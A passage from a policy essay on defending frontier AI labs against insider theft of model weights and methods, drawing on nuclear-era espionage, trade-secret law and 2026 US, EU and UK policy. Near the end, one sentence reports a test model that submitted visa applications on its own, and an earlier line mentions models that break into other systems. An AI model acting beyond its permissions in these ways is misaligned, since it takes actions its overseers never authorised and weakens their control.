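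Staff may resent being watched even if nobody accuses them. Weapons scientists' objections to polygraph tests suggest how strongly researchers can react to an employer's suspicion. Logging who opens a secret file is much less intrusive than a polygraph, but reading private messages or tracking people outside work could do more damage to trust. Researchers who think security staff read everything may stop discussing mistakes in writing, and may avoid contacting a regulator about a dangerous model for fear of being found out.

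A lab can reduce these drawbacks by telling staff what it records, how long it keeps the records and who can see them. It should concentrate monitoring on the systems that hold its most valuable secrets and apply the same rules to executives as to everyone else. Investigators should have to give a specific reason and get approval from outside the security team before they read the content of someone's messages. The lab should also log the investigators' searches, since a spy on the monitoring team could learn as much about the monitoring as Weisband and Philby did about Venona.

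## Dividing the work between company and state

The evidence against Fuchs and Hall came from decrypted Soviet telegrams, which no company could lawfully have collected and decrypted. The nuclear programs relied on governments for this and much else that an AI lab has to buy, request or do without.

| What the state supplied | What a lab can do itself | What still needs a government |
|---|---|---|
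| Secrecy law | Sign contracts and sue over stolen trade secrets | Binding people who never signed a contract |
| Security clearances | Check references, finances and identity | Searching intelligence files and granting the clearance |
| Counterintelligence | Log its own systems and hire former officers | Wiretaps, informants and knowledge of foreign spies' plans |
| Prosecution | Dismiss people and sue them | Arrests, criminal charges and prison |
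| Isolated sites | Build or rent guarded data centers | Restricting how people nearby live and travel |
| Control of the material | Buy chips and secure them | Export controls |

### Secrets that belong to the state

Nuclear programs and AI labs differ most in secrecy law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing atomic weapons or producing fissile material was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, no matter who had paid for the work, unless the government released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The worst violations of the Act could carry the death penalty. Under ordinary classification rules, the government may classify only information that it owns or controls, or that somebody produces for it, so a training method that a lab invents with its own money normally can't be classified.

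The 1946 law came too late to deter Fuchs or Hall at Los Alamos, and it was hard to enforce against outsiders. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the government could use the law to stop someone like Morland from publishing.

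*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes a new classification system that would treat the most dangerous AI models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Classifying AI methods would be harder than classifying bomb designs was. In 1946 nearly all the Americans who knew how to build an atomic bomb had worked for the government, whereas people at companies and universities in many countries work on AI methods. A student who independently discovered a secret training technique might commit a crime by publishing it. Classifying model weights makes more sense, because nobody would independently produce the same file of a trillion numbers. A law that covered only the weights of named models could punish thieves without restricting research.

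Security clearances would also be difficult, because a company cannot grant them or apply on its own behalf. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for particular work. Foreign citizens are normally ineligible, and the investigation can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. Access to secret files also doesn't guarantee a good decision, as MI5's handling of Fuchs showed.

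A rich company can build much of a secure site. AI Frontiers describes thick-walled buildings with armed guards, where phones are banned and the servers have no outside connection. The company would also have to check its hardware for hidden flaws planted in the supply chain. But it can't censor employees' mail, as the Army did at Los Alamos, and it has little control over who else gets the chips it uses, because it is one customer among many. The government had far more control over nuclear material, since the 1946 law made it the owner of all fissile material in the country.

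### Trade secrets and people who change jobs

A private lab has no secrecy law of its own, so it relies mainly on trade-secret law. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing a trade secret a federal crime. The maximum sentence is ten years, or 15 for economic espionage on behalf of a foreign government, the charge that failed against Linwei Ding. Since 2016 companies have also been able to sue thieves in federal court.

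These laws give less protection than nuclear secrecy law in several ways. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so a lab that let every engineer read a valuable method might struggle to prove that it was a trade secret. A rival may also use the same method if its own researchers discover it or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. Once a method becomes generally known, it stops being a trade secret, even if a thief published it. The lab can still sue the thief, but it can't make the method secret again.

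Most frontier labs are in California. Employers there generally cannot enforce non-compete agreements, which forbid people to join a competitor for some time after they leave. The ban dates from 1872, and since 2024 it has covered agreements signed in other states too. California courts also reject the argument that a researcher will inevitably use an old employer's secrets in a similar new job. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may restrict what someone does in a new job if there is evidence of a threatened theft, but not merely because of what the person knows.

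A lab can therefore forbid a departing researcher to reveal its methods, but it can't stop her from joining a competitor immediately. Labs in other places can do more to delay such moves. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some of its British staff to stay away from competitors for up to a year. The nuclear laboratories never faced the problem of staff leaving for competitors on the same scale. A bomb designer who left Los Alamos remained bound by secrecy for life, and no private company nearby was hiring people to design bombs.

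If researchers had to wait a year before working elsewhere, many of the algorithmic secrets they know would be less valuable by the time they could use them. But the wait would also penalize the great majority who steal nothing, and make it harder for someone worried about a lab's conduct to resign. A narrower rule might bar the few people who can copy weights from working for a hostile government for some time after they leave. Congress already restricts some former intelligence staff in this way.

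### Why a company may protect too little

An AI lab earns its money by letting millions of people use what it is trying to protect, whereas the Manhattan Project's contractors were not selling the bomb. DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Every interface to an AI system gives attackers something to probe. Sella Nevo of RAND told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody can extract sensitive information from it. Researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A competitor can also train its own model on another model's answers (distillation). OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models.

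A lab's investors also bear only part of the loss from a theft. A security measure is worth roughly this much each year to whoever would suffer the loss:

value = reduction in the yearly chance of theft × loss from a theft

Suppose a lab could spend $300 million a year to cut the annual chance that its weights are stolen from 10 percent to 5 percent. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion in lost business, the measure is worth $100 million a year to its investors, who would sensibly refuse to pay for it. If the theft would do $20 billion of damage to the country as a whole, the same measure is worth $1 billion a year to the country. These figures are invented, but when a measure is worth more than it costs to the country and less than it costs to the company, the state has a good reason to pay part of the cost or to require the measure.

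Arnold makes a similar argument, calling security spending a strategic co-investment by the government. The payments would need careful auditing, since a company could claim a new office building as a security expense. Some of the money would also go to companies that would have bought the protection anyway.

Companies also have reasons to keep a breach quiet. The news alarms customers and investors, and it may draw regulators' or rivals' attention to other weaknesses. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that listed companies must disclose a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But the company makes that judgment itself, and the rule would not cover a researcher who repeats a method from memory. A state that wants early warnings must make staying silent worse for a company than reporting, or companies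 will be tempted to behave as FDO did over Khan.

### What Washington did in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump issued two documents on advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one of them, an executive order of June 2, set up a voluntary review in which companies let agencies examine a new model for 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order was mainly about what models could do in cyberattacks and did not define which models it covered.

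The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days later, bears more directly on insiders. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with "willing" companies by October 3. The partnerships could include sharing intelligence about threats, testing defenses together, protecting data centers and "assisting with personnel vetting".

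That last phrase is the memorandum's only reference to checking AI companies' staff. It allows agencies to help but does not require them to, and it does not specify which employees they would vet or who would see the results. It also does not change the law, so California's rules on background checks and the federal ban on discrimination by national origin still apply. The classified annex that the memorandum called for by early September may go further. The FBI, which would investigate a suspected spy at a lab, received the memorandum but is not among the agencies told to form the partnerships.

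A partnership also gives the government more influence over the company. The same memorandum directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to switch off or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. A lab that wants the government's help with vetting should find out what other terms it would have to accept.

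In July, some former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

The next step, also voluntary, came on September 29, when leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

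According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised four layers of checks:

- controls on what their models can do and how they behave
- an internal team to test those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board to oversee the rest

Mascellino's account mentions models that break into other systems, but not employees who copy the models. A lab could still have the same auditor and committee examine its protection against insiders, at little extra cost. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although both run data centers that other companies use for their models. According to the Chinese newspaper 新京报's *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026), American media noted that the accord lists no penalties for breaking it.

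On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It would consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risk but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

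The task force's most useful project for insider cases may be a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is in charge of building it. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and they are right to discourage delay. However, their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so they may be thinking more about misbehaving models than about thieves. The task force should state plainly that the system covers theft by staff, including theft of methods. It should also keep reports confidential when companies make them promptly, or companies will be tempted to define "breach" as narrowly as they can.

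Critics of the voluntary approach want the government to take more responsibility. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security matter rather than a private business decision.

### Rules that mention insiders

California and the European Union have been more explicit about insiders. SB 53, the 2025 California law that protects some whistleblowers, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". It sets no minimum standard for that protection, but a company that publishes a false account can face a penalty.

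The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattack and theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, and for training in recognizing insider threats. Developers who sign the code must protect their models against insiders and non-state attackers, but they are not all required to withstand a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI accepted only the chapter that contains these rules, and Meta refused to sign.

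Britain's National Security Act 2023 might have suited Ding's case better. Under it, stealing a trade secret for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison. The law covers a thief who ought reasonably to have known whom the theft was for, but prosecutors must still prove the link to a foreign power, which was the weak point in the case against Ding. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises companies on insider risk, so a British lab can get some help from the state without becoming a military contractor.

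### The case for a military-grade project

People who want the state to do much more argue that no company can defend itself alone against a hostile intelligence service. Arnold points out that the FBI once reported opening a new China-related counterintelligence case every 12 hours. This figure covers the whole economy, and opening a case does not prove that anyone spied, but it suggests a spying effort far beyond what a corporate security team normally faces.

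Arnold doubts that a full Manhattan Project is necessary and proposes three levels of control. The least risky models would be almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to disclose safety tests and keep sensitive details secret under rules the state enforces. For the most dangerous models, the government would audit the data centers, and staff would need clearances and continuing security training. The level would depend partly on how well a model can plan and make decisions on its own. But a developer may not know this until training is well advanced, and a thief could take the weights before anyone has tested them. A lab would therefore have to guess the level in advance and err on the high side.

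The nuclear record only partly supports this position. The Army ran the Manhattan Project with powers that no company has, yet Soviet spies obtained the plutonium bomb's design from two of the project's physicists. More recently, the NSA failed to stop Edward Snowden, a contractor, from taking a huge collection of its files in 2013. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer afterwards, told AI Frontiers that the agency began to require two people to approve high-risk tasks, watched staff for unusual behavior and ran independent audits. A lab can adopt all these measures without becoming part of the government.

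The state was better at finding spies afterwards and at warning of dangers an employer could not see. But wartime counterintelligence suffered because several agencies shared it. The Army had its own security service and kept the FBI at a distance. The FBI first learned of the project in 1943, while bugging a Communist official in California. Responsibility for protecting AI labs is just as divided. The NSA advises on security, the Pentagon is building the system for reporting breaches, the Treasury leads on sharing information about software flaws, and the FBI investigates spies. Arnold thinks the NSA's work will succeed only if the FBI's counterintelligence staff cooperate. A lab needs a single office to call and should know which one before anything goes wrong.

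Sharing secrets with the government also increases the number of people who could betray them. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could become targets. A spy inside one lab can usually betray only that lab, but an official who reviews five labs could betray all five. Labs should therefore let officials examine models on the labs' own machines where possible, and hand over only the details needed for a review.

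### Staff, speed and oversight

Critics of a state-run project expect the best researchers to refuse to join. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up rather than live in rural North Dakota. The Manhattan Project recruited during a world war, when many scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and even then it had to drop its plan to put them in uniform. Many left Los Alamos soon after the war ended. An AI project would have to recruit without that common purpose and compete with employers who pay far more. These recruiting problems are a strong argument against moving whole companies to guarded sites, but a weaker argument against strict rules for the few dozen people who can copy a model's weights.

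It is less clear that state control would slow research. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb within three years of the Army's taking charge, despite limiting what each worker could know. It had first claim on money, materials and people, which may have saved more time than the secrecy lost. An AI project with the same priority might also be fast. But if each new researcher had to wait nine months for a clearance, the cost of a given level of AI performance would fall almost sevenfold during the wait, at the 13-fold yearly rate assumed earlier. A state-run project would therefore need useful, less sensitive work for people awaiting clearance.

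The nuclear record gives firmer evidence of the danger of concentrated power. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into wasteful military spending, began asking about the mysterious plants the Army was building. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Truman did not receive a full briefing on the bomb until he had been president for nearly two weeks, and he had to decide whether to use it within four months of taking office. Only a few members of Congress knew what they were paying for, partly because the project's leaders feared interference and deliberately kept the others uninformed.

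The officials in charge of secrecy also gave away useful information, partly for political reasons. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government released a detailed technical history, the Smyth Report. General Groves wanted one official account to set the limit of what people could discuss, and he feared that uncontrolled disclosures would start a dispute that ended up in Congress. Soviet engineers used the report as a guide to methods of separating uranium and as a checklist of problems to solve.

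Secrecy also hid harm to people. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered that documents about experiments on humans stay secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Keeping these documents secret did nothing to stop anyone from building a bomb. Most of the patients' families learned the truth only in the 1990s.

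The experiments stayed hidden because the people responsible for them could also decide what was secret. An AI lab's executives can likewise hide an embarrassing test result today by calling it confidential. Hiding it would be easier in a state-run project, because an employee who revealed the result could go to prison, not just lose their job.

A government that wants to classify parts of AI research should therefore give someone outside the project the power to review those decisions. Inspectors with security clearances could report to Congress as well as to the president, and safety researchers could have a legal right to show them any test result. The law could also forbid classifying information just to prevent embarrassment, as the rules for ordinary classified documents already do. Such a ban is hard to enforce when only the people who classified a document can see it, so the inspectors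 would need to read a random sample of what the project keeps secret.
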